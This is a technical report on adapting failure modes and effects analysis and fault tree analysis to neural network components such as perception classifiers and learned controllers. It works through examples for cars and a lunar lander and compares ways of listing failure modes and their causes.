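# Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Fault Trees for Neural Network Components

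## What FMEA and fault trees claim, and how neural networks go wrong

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis are the two standard methods engineers use to find how a system can fail and to argue that the dangerous failures are rare enough. An FMEA is a table that lists each way a part can fail and the effect on the whole system. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with one unwanted event and traces the combinations of failures that would cause it. Engineers developed both methods for valves, relays and electronics. This report examines how the methods apply when one of the parts is a neural network, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Such a network might detect pedestrians for a car or choose a robot's next movement.

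A 1949 US military procurement procedure called MIL-P-1629 formalized FMEA, according to the engineering association IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*. Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the fault tree in 1962, and engineers first applied it to the Minuteman nuclear missile, according to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*.

Both methods are still in everyday use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts FMEA among the basic tools for building safety-critical systems. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* notes that many safety standards require a fault tree, including those for aviation software and nuclear instrumentation.

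### One row of an FMEA

An FMEA worksheet has one row for each failure mode, a way a component can fail to do its job, as seen at its output. For a car that finds obstacles with a front camera and a radar, one row for the camera might read as follows (the ratings are invented).

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Front camera |
| Function | Supply images of the road to the obstacle detector |
| Failure mode | No image |
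| Failure cause | Corroded connector |
| Local effect | Obstacle detector receives nothing from the camera |
| System effect | Car detects obstacles by radar alone |
| Severity | 7 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 2 |
| Risk priority number | 42 |

Every entry below the function depends on it, because an analyst can judge that a part has failed only by comparing its behavior with a statement of what it should do. Under the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the analyst checks each function against a short list of prompts, or guidewords: operating too early, not operating on time, operating intermittently, not stopping on time, losing output, and giving degraded output. The last item is "other unique failure conditions", which the analyst must fill in from knowledge of the system. The worksheet's rows may represent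 physical parts or functions. If they represent functions, regardless of how those functions are implemented, the worksheet is a functional FMEA.

The cause column records what produces the failure mode. One mode often has several causes. For example, a cut cable or a dead image sensor would also leave the detector without a picture. The effect columns list the consequences, from the neighbouring part up to the car.

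Severity, occurrence and detection are ratings, commonly from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Severity rates the harm, occurrence how often the failure is likely to arise, and detection how hard it is to catch in time. The lost image scores only 2 for detection because missing frames trigger a fault code at once. Its risk priority number is the product of the three ratings, 7 × 3 × 2 = 42. Teams use this number only to rank failures, working through the table from the highest number down. A failure that could kill (severity 10) but is rare and easy to catch (2 and 2) scores 40, just below the lost camera image, though a sensible team would not treat it as the lesser problem. Department of Defense analysts don't use the product. They sort failure modes into four severity categories, from minor to catastrophic, and rank them by severity and probability of occurrence together.

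In each row of an FMEA, the analyst assumes that the listed failure is the only one in the system. The Department of Defense makes an exception for undetectable failures, for which the analyst must also consider the effect of a second failure. Engineers use fault trees to analyze combinations of failures more generally.

### A fault tree with three basic events

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and identifies its immediate, necessary and sufficient causes. The analyst then repeats this step for each cause until reaching failures for which data exist, called basic events. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate joins failures that must all occur.

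For the car with a camera and a radar, let the top event be "obstacle not reported". Suppose that on any one journey the camera channel fails with probability 0.001, the radar channel fails with probability 0.01, and the car loses power to both with probability 0.000001. An obstacle goes unreported if both channels fail or if the power goes. With C, R and P for the basic events, a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR:

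top event = (C · R) + P

A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event. Five combinations qualify here, but three of them (C with P, R with P, and all three together) contain more than they need, since a loss of power does the damage alone. Striking those out leaves the minimal cut sets, {C, R} and {P}. To get the probability of the top event, multiply within each minimal cut set and add the results:

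- {C, R}: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- {P}: 0.000001
- Top event: 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011

That is 11 in a million journeys. The sum double-counts journeys on which both cut sets occur, but those are one in a hundred billion. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) put the error from adding the probabilities this way at 10% or less when every basic event has a probability below 0.1.

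The tree also shows which improvements would help most. Halving the camera's failure probability would bring the total down to 0.000006, while halving the chance of a power loss would bring it only to 0.0000105. Real trees are often lopsided in the same way. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability.

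A figure such as the camera's 0.001 is usually calculated from a failure rate, λ, in failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. A camera that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a probability of about 0.001 of failing on a ten-hour journey. Assuming a constant rate is a strong assumption, because it means that the part does not wear out and that testing before delivery has removed every unit with an early defect, leaving only failures that are, in the handbook's phrase, "purely random".

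### What the analyses let an engineer claim

The qualitative claim is that the analysts have considered every credible failure and that no single failure causes the accident. FMEA provides most of the support for this claim. The Department of Defense asks analysts to document "all probable failures" within stated ground rules, and to list separately the single failure points, meaning items whose failure brings down the system with nothing to compensate. In a fault tree, a single failure point appears as a minimal cut set with one member. The toy tree has one, {P}, so the car's maker could not truthfully make the claim. It would need to add a second power supply or give a good argument for accepting only one.

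The quantitative claim is that the top event's probability is below the safety target, which is the highest acceptable probability for that event. The toy car's top event has a probability of 0.000011 per journey, so the car meets a target of 0.00002 but not one of 0.00001.

An organisation can make the first claim without the second, as NASA did for years. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, someone early in the Apollo programme calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back, and the answer was unacceptably low. Because of this result, NASA avoided such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

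Between them the two claims need a complete list of failures, stable probabilities, and known dependence between failures.

Calculations from an FMEA or a fault tree assume that the list of failures is complete. A failure that nobody thought of has no row in the FMEA and no place in the tree, so it is in effect given a probability of zero. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive", because the analyst includes only those judged realistic. One partial remedy is to reserve a row for the remaining failures and assume the worst about them. The handbook's example is a pair of amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In experience, 90% of failures are open circuits, which the other amplifier covers, and 5% are short circuits, which take out the system. The other 5% come from 28 assorted modes. Treating all 28 as fatal gives a probability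 of 0.0002 that a single failure takes out the pair, compared with 0.002 if every amplifier failure counted as fatal. This method works only because experience with that type of amplifier shows that the remaining modes account for 5% of failures.

*Stable probabilities.* A failure probability estimated in one setting has to hold in the setting where the system runs. Boeing's engineers saw early that it may not, even for hardware. An aircraft engine fails more often at full power than at idle, so its failure rate changes during a flight, and the analyst needs data from conditions as close as possible to real operation. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank data sources accordingly, with records of the same component on actual missions at the top and general reliability handbooks at the bottom.

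*Known dependence.* Multiplying 0.001 by 0.01 is valid only if a camera failure doesn't make a radar failure more likely. Anything that can disable both at once, as heavy snow might, makes the product too low. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example of three redundant parts, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If the parts fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is one in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that all three share, such as a manufacturing flaw, the probability is one in 100,000, ten thousand times higher. An analyst can include the shared cause in a fault tree as a basic event, but only if someone has identified it and estimated its probability.

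### Neural networks and how they fail

Engineers have decades of records on how connectors and valves fail, so they can often meet these conditions closely enough for such parts. Software fit the conditions poorly from the start, and the Department of Defense excluded it from the 1980 procedure. Neural networks fit them even less well than other software does.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by fitting the function to examples. Most commonly, they collect inputs labeled with the right answers, such as road images on which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. They run the images through the function, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. The developers hope the fitted function will also give good answers on new inputs, and they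 test this on images they held back from the fitting.

Perception networks include classifiers, which assign an image to one class on a fixed list, and detectors, which also mark where each object lies in the image. Other networks make decisions, taking in a description of the situation and returning an action such as a steering angle. Developers often train these by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes actions that earn a reward more likely. The National Academies say this method has produced highly effective controllers for complex systems, but warn that the same controllers can become unstable and crash.

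Nobody writes down the rule by which the network recognises a pedestrian. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that designers mostly do not choose the features a network extracts from an image, and that people can neither interpret most of those features nor analyse them formally. The training examples serve as the specification. The National Academies conclude that this specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input. This causes a problem in the second entry of an FMEA row, the function. "Detect pedestrians" is easy to write there, but it does not specify what the network should do with a pedestrian half hidden behind a van at dusk.

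Networks make errors partly because the training images may leave gaps and the people who draw the boxes make mistakes. Fitting also tends to reduce accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. Sometimes a network learns a coincidental pattern in the data. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. They conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that the designer of the surrounding system has to allow for its errors.

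*Misclassification* is the plainest failure. A stop sign goes in and "speed limit" comes out.

Networks usually attach a confidence score to each answer, and *overconfidence* means that these scores are too high. For example, a network is overconfident if it attaches 99% confidence to each of a thousand answers and only 900 are right. Abrecht and colleagues say that poorly calibrated confidence is typical of deep networks, and that calibration gets worse on inputs unlike the training data, where a warning to the rest of the system matters most. Part of the reason is that classifiers commonly divide a total of 1 among the classes on their list, so an object that belongs to none of them still gets a class and a score.

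*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those its developers trained or tested it on. Suppose developers train a network to read medical scans using data from a university hospital, and a rural hospital then adopts it. Conditions that were rare at the university hospital may be common at the rural one, and the network's error rate goes up.

*Silent degradation* is a fall in accuracy that produces no error signal. For example, a detector trained before electric scooters spread through a city labels their riders as pedestrians, who move quite differently. It makes slightly more errors each month but still delivers well-formed output at the usual speed. Unlike a corroded connector, it sets off no fault code, so an accurate detection rating in the FMEA would be near 10. A gradual decline also fits badly into a fault tree, in which every event either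 happens or does not. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the same problem with a valve that opens partway.

Engineers can add a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, but the monitor is often a learned component with errors of its own. It misses some unfamiliar objects because, as the National Academies explain, a network learns to represent only the aspects of an image that its training task required. If a new object differs from the known ones in some other respect, the network represents it much as it represents them, and the monitor does not flag it.

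### Modes, causes and effects, random and systematic

These terms belong in different columns of an FMEA worksheet. Misclassification and overconfidence are failure modes, because they appear in the network's output. Distribution shift is a failure cause. Silent degradation means that failure modes become more frequent over time without anyone noticing, so it affects the occurrence and detection ratings.

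Abrecht and colleagues trace one failure from cause to effect. A car meets a sign that requires it to stop, but the sign is of a type unlike any in the network's training data. The cause is the gap in the data together with the encounter with the sign, the failure mode is the network's failure to recognise the sign, and the effect is that the car drives on. But if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the car stops and no harm follows. Because a wrong output does not always cause an accident, the analyst has to trace it through the rest of the car to find its effect.

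Whether an event is a failure mode, an effect or a cause depends on the level of the analysis. In a fuel system that Stamatelatos and colleagues describe, "valve unable to open" is a mode of the valve, an effect of a stuck actuator, and a cause of failure for the subsystem containing both. Likewise, a missed pedestrian is a mode of the network and a cause of trouble for the software that plans the car's path. Worksheets don't always separate modes from causes. The sample worksheet for a ballast system in the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* puts both in one column. Combining them may do little harm for pumps, whose causes of failure are familiar, but for a network it would obscure the causes, which analysts disagree about.

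The distinction between random and systematic failures matters a lot for fault trees. A random failure, such as a part wearing out, happens at an unpredictable time, but engineers can measure its rate across many copies of the part. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Early fault trees assumed random failures. The ground rules in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written for the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s, require contractors to assume that failures occur at random and to start from "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated".

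A car can run past an unfamiliar stop sign even when nothing in it has broken and it is built as designed, properly connected and properly operated. Every other car with the same network will misread that sign under the same conditions, whether this year or next. The element of chance is how often such signs turn up on the road. Engineers disagree about whether that frequency can serve as a failure probability or whether a network has no failure rate at all.

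## The view that a short list of wrong outputs covers a network

An engineer can write an FMEA for a network without first deciding whether the network has a failure rate. The simplest way is to treat the network as a sealed unit, ignore its parameters and training images, and list the ways its output can differ from what the rest of the system needs. The result is a functional FMEA. Its supporters can claim that the list of failure modes is complete, which hardware engineers can rarely claim about their own lists.

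### Completeness by logic

Suppose a car's planning software needs a certain output within a certain window of time. The output is missing if it never arrives, wrong if its content is unacceptable, and mistimed if its content is acceptable but it arrives outside the window. Otherwise it is right, so these three categories cover every failure. An output that arrives when the planner needed none, such as a pedestrian reported on an empty road, counts as wrong because the right content was "nothing there".

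Stamatelatos and colleagues used amplifier failures known from experience, and a new type of amplifier might fail in a way that engineers have never seen. A network may also go wrong internally in ways that nobody has imagined. But such a fault can affect the rest of the car only through a missing, wrong or mistimed output, and the table already has a row for that.

The approach also has practical advantages. People cannot interpret most of what a network computes internally, so analysts could describe few internal failures. A carmaker can write the table even if the network's supplier keeps the design secret. The rows also stay valid after retraining, as long as the network's function stays the same.

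Logic can also improve a list that grew out of practice. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI components* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the FMEA handbook that the American and German car industries published jointly in 2019. The handbook lists seven kinds of function failure (no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed), which its publishers do not present as exhaustive. Campean and colleagues compared the seven with a grid that crosses content (correct, incorrect or none) with timing (early, on time or late), and found that the handbook had "delayed" but not "early". They added "early function" as a separate category because one team might have filed a correct output that came too soon under "unintended" and another under "intermittent".

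They also match the categories to the type of output. A distance can be too large or too small, but a class label can only be a different label, so "exceeding" does not apply to labels. Their example is a network that reads speed-limit signs for a cruise control and outputs the limit and the distance to where it begins. They list the failure modes of each output separately, then combine them into what they call "a complete list of function failure modes". The list covers two complaints from drivers of cars with such a feature, that the car brakes hard after misreading a limit as too low and that it misses signs altogether.

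### The European space handbook

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations write common standards, recommends the same approach for spacecraft. Its *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) divides failure modes into two groups. In the first, the network doesn't perform its function, or performs it wrongly or at the wrong time. In the second, an input or output is wrong in amount (too much or too little), value, range or type, as when one program sends a 32-bit number and the next expects 16 bits.

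The handbook's sample table applies this taxonomy to a module that calculates a pressure. The table has eight rows, three for the function and five for inputs and outputs, followed by a row containing only an ellipsis. The cause and effect columns are empty, for each project to fill in.

Some rows overlap. A reading of 3 bar from a tank at 5 bar is both a function performed wrongly and an incorrect value. The overlap creates some duplicate work for the analyst but leaves no gap. Mixing inputs with outputs is more awkward, because a wrong input is a failure cause for the network and a failure mode of whatever supplied it. Campean and colleagues report that the car industry's handbook avoids this by assigning a wrong input to the preceding function in the chain.

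ECSS explicitly tells analysts to treat the model as "the lowest unit of software" and to assume that nothing in its training is relevant to safety. They also leave out environmental influences. Because the table deals with interfaces and how failures spread, they can write it before anyone has decided how to build the model. ECSS does not offer the handbook for the most critical class of software, where a failure could be catastrophic and nothing else would compensate for it.

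### Guidewords for machine-learned perception

A pressure is a single number, whereas a camera image of a street may contain dozens of objects. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, took richer prompts from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed for flows through pipes. HAZOP analysts apply guidewords such as "more" and "reverse" to each flow. Molloy and McDermid kept nine of the eleven standard guidewords and reinterpreted them for perception. They dropped "before" and "after" because it matters to the planner which objects are present, not the order in which the system found them. They also added "intermittent".

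| Guideword | Wrong output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Relevant object missed | Pedestrians behind trees at a level crossing |
| More | Too many objects reported | Joints in a concrete taxiway read as painted lines |
| Less | Too few objects reported | Only some lane markings recognised |
| As well as | Object reported that is not there | Clouds read as a crossing truck |
| Part of | Part of the scene missed | One of two overlapping pedestrians |
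| Other than | Wrong class | The moon read as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Wrong sign or direction | Approaching pedestrian reported as walking away |
| Early | Object reported sooner than needed | Car responds unnecessarily |
| Late | Object reported too late for safety | Pedestrian recognised 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Intermittent | Object comes and goes, or changes class | Pedestrian repeatedly reclassified |

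Five of these overlap heavily, and Molloy and McDermid think that analysts may eventually reduce them to false positives and false negatives.

The examples for "late" and "intermittent" come from one crash. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. In the seconds before the impact, the car's software repeatedly reclassified her, each time discarding the record of her movement. At one point it predicted she would move along the turn lanes instead of across the road.

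This is probably the best evidence for the sealed-unit view. The unstable label did so much damage because of how the rest of the software handled it. An analyst who asked what would happen if the label kept changing could have found that flaw without knowing anything about the network. The history of the guideword "intermittent" supports the view less well. Molloy and McDermid added it because of experience with malfunctions like this one, and they grant that it could count as a special case of "no or not". The older guideword covered the failure in principle but might not have prompted anyone to think of it.

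The worked example is a car that uses a camera to keep itself in the centre of its lane. The car needs to know several quantities, including the drivable area, the lane markings, its position in the lane, its orientation and the curvature of the lane. The analyst applies the guidewords to each quantity, describes each resulting deviation, and records the hazard, the possible causes, and the consequences on a motorway, on a main road and in town. For example, if the camera system recognises fewer lane markings than there are, the car may drift across lanes on a motorway or into oncoming traffic on a main road. These five quantities produce 21 deviations, or 63 combinations of deviation and road type. Almost everything that could go wrong inside the network comes under one recurring entry in the cause column, "incorrect interpretation of camera data".

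Some rows let an engineer calculate how accurate the network's estimate has to be. A car rounding a bend of radius r at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and Molloy and McDermid take 3 m/s² as the limit in normal operation. On a bend with a radius of 150 m, the car can go at up to √(3 × 150), or about 21 m/s. Suppose the network underestimates the curvature and reports a radius of 200 m. The car then enters at √(3 × 200), or about 24.5 m/s, and its real sideways acceleration is 600/150 = 4 m/s², which is above the limit.

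None of the 21 deviations uses "early" or "late", although a car that recognises the lane markings a second late could leave the road on a bend. The guidewords may cover every possible output, but analysts still have to apply them all, and Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion". They suggest skipping a guideword when it only repeats a result from an earlier one.

### A worked table for an obstacle classifier

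A network might classify each object ahead of a car ten times a second, using ten classes such as pedestrian, cyclist, truck and traffic cone. The planner uses the label to predict how the object will move. A short FMEA might read as follows (the severity ratings are invented).

| Failure mode | Effect on the car | Severity | Design response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label for an object in the lane | Planner treats the lane as clear | 10 | Brake for any solid radar return in the lane |
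| Label where there is no object | Hard braking; a following car may hit it | 7 | Brake gently until radar confirms |
| Pedestrian labelled as traffic cone | Planner expects no movement and passes too close | 9 | Leave room around anything that could be a person |
| Cone labelled as pedestrian | Car slows without need | 3 | Accept |
| Correct label one second late | At 15 m/s, car is 15 m closer before it reacts | 9 | Drive more slowly where people may step out |
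| Label alternates between classes | Planner restarts its prediction each time | 9 | Keep the movement record when the class changes |

An engineer can adopt every response in the last column without examining the inside of the network. But the table is short only because it includes just two of the many possible wrong labels. The network can mistake each of the ten classes for any of the nine others, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 possible confusions. Adding "nothing there" as an eleventh class, to cover misses and false alarms, makes 11 × 10 = 110, and considering each on three types of road makes 330. A network with 100 classes has 9,900 confusions, even without distinguishing road types. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki's classification FMEA (2019) uses misclassifications as its failure modes and assesses the risk of each by tracing it from perception to the control of the car.

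Few teams would fill in 330 rows with much care, so it makes sense to merge rows that have the same effect. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) sorts perception errors into two types, those that make the situation look more dangerous than it is and those that make it look less dangerous. It counts an error as safety-relevant only if the error triggers an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or prevents a necessary one. Another option is to choose different classes. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) derives them from legal requirements on driving, collision safety and what sensors can tell apart. If the ten classes fell into three groups that call for different driving, only 3 × 2 = 6 confusions between groups would remain.

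Merging wrong outputs into a short list of failure modes depends on the rest of the car and the driving situation, because, as the thesis *Between environmental perception and decision-making* points out, these determine whether an error is hazardous. Confusing a van with a truck may be harmless until a software update makes the planner leave trucks more room. The list of modes would still be complete, but some severity ratings would be out of date.

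### A network that chooses actions

The same guidewords apply to a decision network, with actions in place of objects. In its handbook, ECSS gives the example of a lunar lander that uses a learned model's height estimate to decide when to fire its engines, and works out what happens if they fire too late or too early. If a network made the whole decision, the table might continue as follows. Severities are on ECSS's scale, where "critical" includes loss of the mission.

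| Guideword | Action | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Fires too late | Lander crashes | Critical |
| Early | Fires too early | Longer descent, more fuel used | Minor, given enough spare fuel |
| Not | Never fires | Lander crashes | Critical |
| Less | Burn too short | Hard landing | Critical |
| More | Burn too long | Lander stops short of the surface and wastes fuel | Major |
| Intermittent | Engine cuts out and restarts | Uneven descent; engine may not relight | Critical |
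| Other than | Fires a side thruster instead | Lander tips over | Critical |

The proposed remedies are again outside the network. ECSS suggests adding extra height sensors and running a conventional algorithm in parallel, which it prefers to running a second network. The conventional algorithm's estimate would be coarser than the network's, but a simple rule could decide which one controls the engines when they disagree.

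Actions are harder to judge than labels. A person can tell from an image whether it shows a pedestrian, but can't tell from one when a lander should have fired its engine. An engineer has to calculate the last safe moment from the lander's speed, height and thrust before anyone can say it fired too late. In a longer series of actions, an early choice may be harmful only because of what the network does next.

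### Accurate outputs that cause accidents

Smith, Denney and Pai argue in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (2020) that a list of failures is too narrow, because a network can contribute to an accident without failing. They classify a network's hazardous outputs by whether it behaved as its developers expected from testing and whether the output was accurate, meaning the correct class, a near-exact estimate or the action that earns the most reward. This gives four "hazard contribution modes": expected and accurate, expected with error, unexpected and accurate, and unexpected with error.

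The two accurate modes are the difficult ones for the sealed-unit view. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, road workers have removed the old lane markings but traces remain. The network finds the traces and measures the distance to them correctly, so the car steers into a neighbouring lane. In another, developers use reinforcement learning to train an aircraft to avoid collisions, and it learns that banking left often works. When it meets another aircraft head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. The other pilot does, but the network banks left, and the aircraft may collide.

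If "right" means matching the label or earning the reward, both outputs would pass as right. A defender of the short list can answer that "right" should mean what the system needs. The car needs the markings now in force, so reporting the old ones is a wrong output, under the guideword "other than". That answer seems correct, and Smith and colleagues want analysts to use their modes alongside FMEA. But the list is then complete only relative to what the function column says the right output is, and developers often turn to machine learning because nobody can specify that in full. An analyst who has never thought about removed markings will write "report distance to lane markings" as the function, go through every guideword, and still miss the hazard.

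### Confidence and time as part of the output

A table that lists only wrong labels leaves out overconfidence, because a network can be overconfident even when all its labels are right. The obvious fix is to count the confidence score as part of the output. If the car slows down whenever confidence falls below 80%, the table can list "confidence too high" as a failure whose effect is that the car keeps its speed when it should slow down.

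The repair changes what an output is, though, because overconfidence appears only in a batch of answers. Labels with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten, so one wrong label at 90% does not show that the score was too high. The analyst therefore has to write a row for batches of answers, and choose how large a batch to use and how large a gap between confidence and accuracy counts as a failure.

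Missed objects raise a similar problem on a scale of seconds. Missing an obstacle in one image does little harm if the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If an obstacle comes into range at 100 m, the car can travel for 75 m, or 3.75 seconds, before it has to brake. The network can therefore miss the obstacle in the first 37 images and the car can still stop in time. After 38 misses the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s, and after 45 at more than 15 m/s.

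The misses need not be consecutive. Assume that the car holds its speed when it detects nothing and brakes fully when it detects the obstacle. Then any 37 misses during the approach are safe, because a car that has already slowed covers less ground during each later miss. The useful failure mode is "38 or more misses during one approach", which describes a sequence of outputs. An engineer can find it by working backwards from the crash to the gap in braking, then to the pattern of misses that could cause the gap. If the car also has software that keeps track of an object through a few missed images, the detector can miss more before braking is affected.

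*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) likewise defines both single misperceptions and patterns of them. It distinguishes a miss close to the car, which is hazardous, from one far away, which may be benign. A row reading "object missed" cannot have one sensible severity rating, since the same failure mode can be harmless or fatal depending on how long the miss lasts and how far away the object is.

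Silent degradation takes months, and no single approach to an obstacle would reveal it. The car industry's handbook has a category for it, "degraded function", meaning a loss of performance over time. Campean and colleagues drop that category for class labels because, they argue, degraded information is simply an incorrect value. That is true of each label, but it leaves the analysis table without a row for the trend. An analyst can restore that row by treating the monthly error rate as an output with an upper limit. The car does not produce that figure, so someone has to keep collecting correct labels to compare with the network's.

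The categories right, missing, wrong and mistimed apply equally well to a label, a sequence or a month of driving, so the analyst cannot use them to choose which of those outputs to put in the table.

### When failures happen, and how often

Two classifiers can have identical tables of wrong outputs even if one misses one pedestrian in ten and the other misses one in a million. The tables also omit when failures occur. If the first classifier fails mainly at dusk, its owner could avoid most of the danger by driving only in full daylight. Finding out when failures occur takes other work, such as cataloguing causes or using guidewords to identify rare road conditions, as in *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026).

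Defenders of the short list reply that severity and most design decisions depend only on a failure's effect. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating a model as a component that "may make mistakes for unknown reasons at unknown times" and designing the system so that those mistakes cause no trouble. Under the ECSS procedure, engineers ask for each failure mode in the FMEA what intervention would stop it from spreading, what rules should govern that intervention, and which option restricts the network least. They build the answers into a "safety cage" that intervenes when the network's output leaves a safe range. A radar that stops a car for any solid object in its lane works equally well whether the classifier missed the object because of fog or a labelling error.

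The reply is convincing where the fallback is cheap and does not depend on the network, as with a second height sensor on the lander. It is weaker where reducing one failure mode makes another more common. Suppose that making the car brake at a lower confidence that a pedestrian is ahead would prevent one missed pedestrian and add 200 needless emergency stops per million kilometres. Engineers could not decide whether to make the change from severity ratings of 10 for the miss and 7 for the needless stop alone. They would also need to know those two counts and how often another car is following closely.

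ECSS does not treat the network entirely as a black box either. In the lander example, it suggests that a height estimate may be wrong because some input values were too rare in the training data. As one safeguard, it proposes a program that checks whether the network's outputs on new data fall within the range expected for similar data from training and testing. To build this program, an engineer has to know what data the developers used, and a table of wrong outputs does not include that information.

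## The view that the causes of wrong outputs must be listed too

ECSS can propose that check on the lander's height estimate only because it names a possible cause of error. Other analysts think every row of an FMEA should name possible causes. They think the table is worth the effort only if it lists causes that engineers can act on, rather than just wrong outputs such as "pedestrian missed".

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in fog, and the car's radar is too weak to make up for it. A table of wrong outputs has one row for this failure, whatever its cause. The training images may include hardly any fog. They may include plenty, but the people who drew the boxes left out pedestrians they could barely see. Or the car's software may sharpen foggy images in a way that the developers never applied during training. Collecting more foggy images would fix the first problem but do little for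 the third. It could make the second worse if the same people labelled the new images under the same instructions.

Abrecht and colleagues argue that addressing wrong outputs directly is not enough, because the right remedy depends on the cause. They add that causes such as poor labelling recur from project to project, so a company can reuse its list of causes, whereas a remedy usually has to suit one particular system. At *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), a webinar hosted by the self-driving truck developer Torc, the safety engineer Krzysztof Pennar criticised analyses that simply prescribe better training data. Pennar said the team may already have the right data, but with systematic annotation errors in it.

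Some of these analysts list weaknesses of the network, and others list the errors people can make while developing it.

### Catalogues of weaknesses

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, listed nine "safety concerns" for networks that perceive the road. They worked at Bosch, which supplies parts to carmakers. The table gives these concerns, mostly with the paper's examples, and its last column classifies each by the role it would have in an FMEA.

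| Safety concern | Example | Role in an FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Data do not represent the real world | Another version of the car has its camera at a different angle | Failure cause |
| Distribution shift over time | New vehicles look different from old ones | Failure cause |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Nobody can tell which features of an image led to an answer | Obstacle to finding causes |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Test drives would almost never meet the situation by chance | Obstacle to testing |
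| Unreliable confidence | High score for an input far from the training data | Failure mode |
| Brittleness | A printed patch in the street changes the answer | Failure cause |
| Test data too similar to training data | Neighbouring video frames end up in both sets | Distorts test results |
| Poor labels | People draw boxes in the wrong place | Failure cause; also distorts test results |
| Metrics that ignore safety | A pedestrian missed at 500 m counts as much as one just ahead | Distorts test results |

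Four of the nine concerns do not make any output wrong. For example, putting near-copies of training images into the test set doesn't change the network, but it makes the test score too high, so the developers may release the network too soon. In an FMEA, that would worsen the detection rating of other rows. Willers and colleagues define a concern broadly enough to include both kinds, so an analyst must separate them before filling in a cause column.

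The third concern, according to Willers and colleagues, is that people can hardly ever trace a network's answer back to the data in the image. This makes failure causes difficult and sometimes impossible to identify, which hinders fault tree analysis. Developers can partly work around this without understanding the network, by counting the foggy images in the training set or having a second person redraw a sample of the boxes. But a shortage of foggy images is only a suspected cause of the misses until developers add more, retrain the network, and see whether the misses become rarer.

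In their 2024 catalogue, Abrecht and colleagues extended the list to fourteen concerns. Six stayed the same. The first became four: nobody can specify the operating conditions in full, the data do not cover them, the data contain biases, and the data differ from what the car's own sensors deliver. One new concern is a mismatch between what developers intend, what they specify and what they get. The other is side effects of training decisions. For example, a standard training formula penalises a network equally for mistaking a person for road and a bus for a truck, though the first mistake is far more dangerous.

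The fourteen concerns are grouped into four categories (the open world, data, the network's characteristics, and evaluation), partly so that a company can tell which team should deal with each. Some concerns overlap. A change in the inputs counts as one concern if the world has changed and as another if the developers recorded their data with a different camera. Although the same monitoring program might detect both, the developers can replace the camera data but can't control the world.

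The causes in different rows also affect one another. Abrecht and colleagues note that training a network to resist deliberately misleading images can reduce its accuracy on ordinary ones. An engineer who fixes one cause at a time may therefore worsen a problem addressed earlier.

### Rating a weakness

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, go further than the catalogues and attach ratings. They assess five limitations of camera-based perception in cars that drive themselves: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. For accidents, they follow the car industry's standard hazard analysis, which rates how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether a driver could prevent it. For attacks, they rate the impact and how feasible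 the attack is. Three of their rows on attacks and other threats read, in shortened form:

| Limitation | Threat | Impact | Feasibility | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | Unfamiliar object makes the network fail | High | Medium: rare input | High | More varied training data; detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Lack of efficiency | Slow output delays planning | Medium | Low: internal issue | Low | Accept and monitor |
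| Lack of robustness | Sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road | High | Medium: attacker must get close | High | Training on misleading images |

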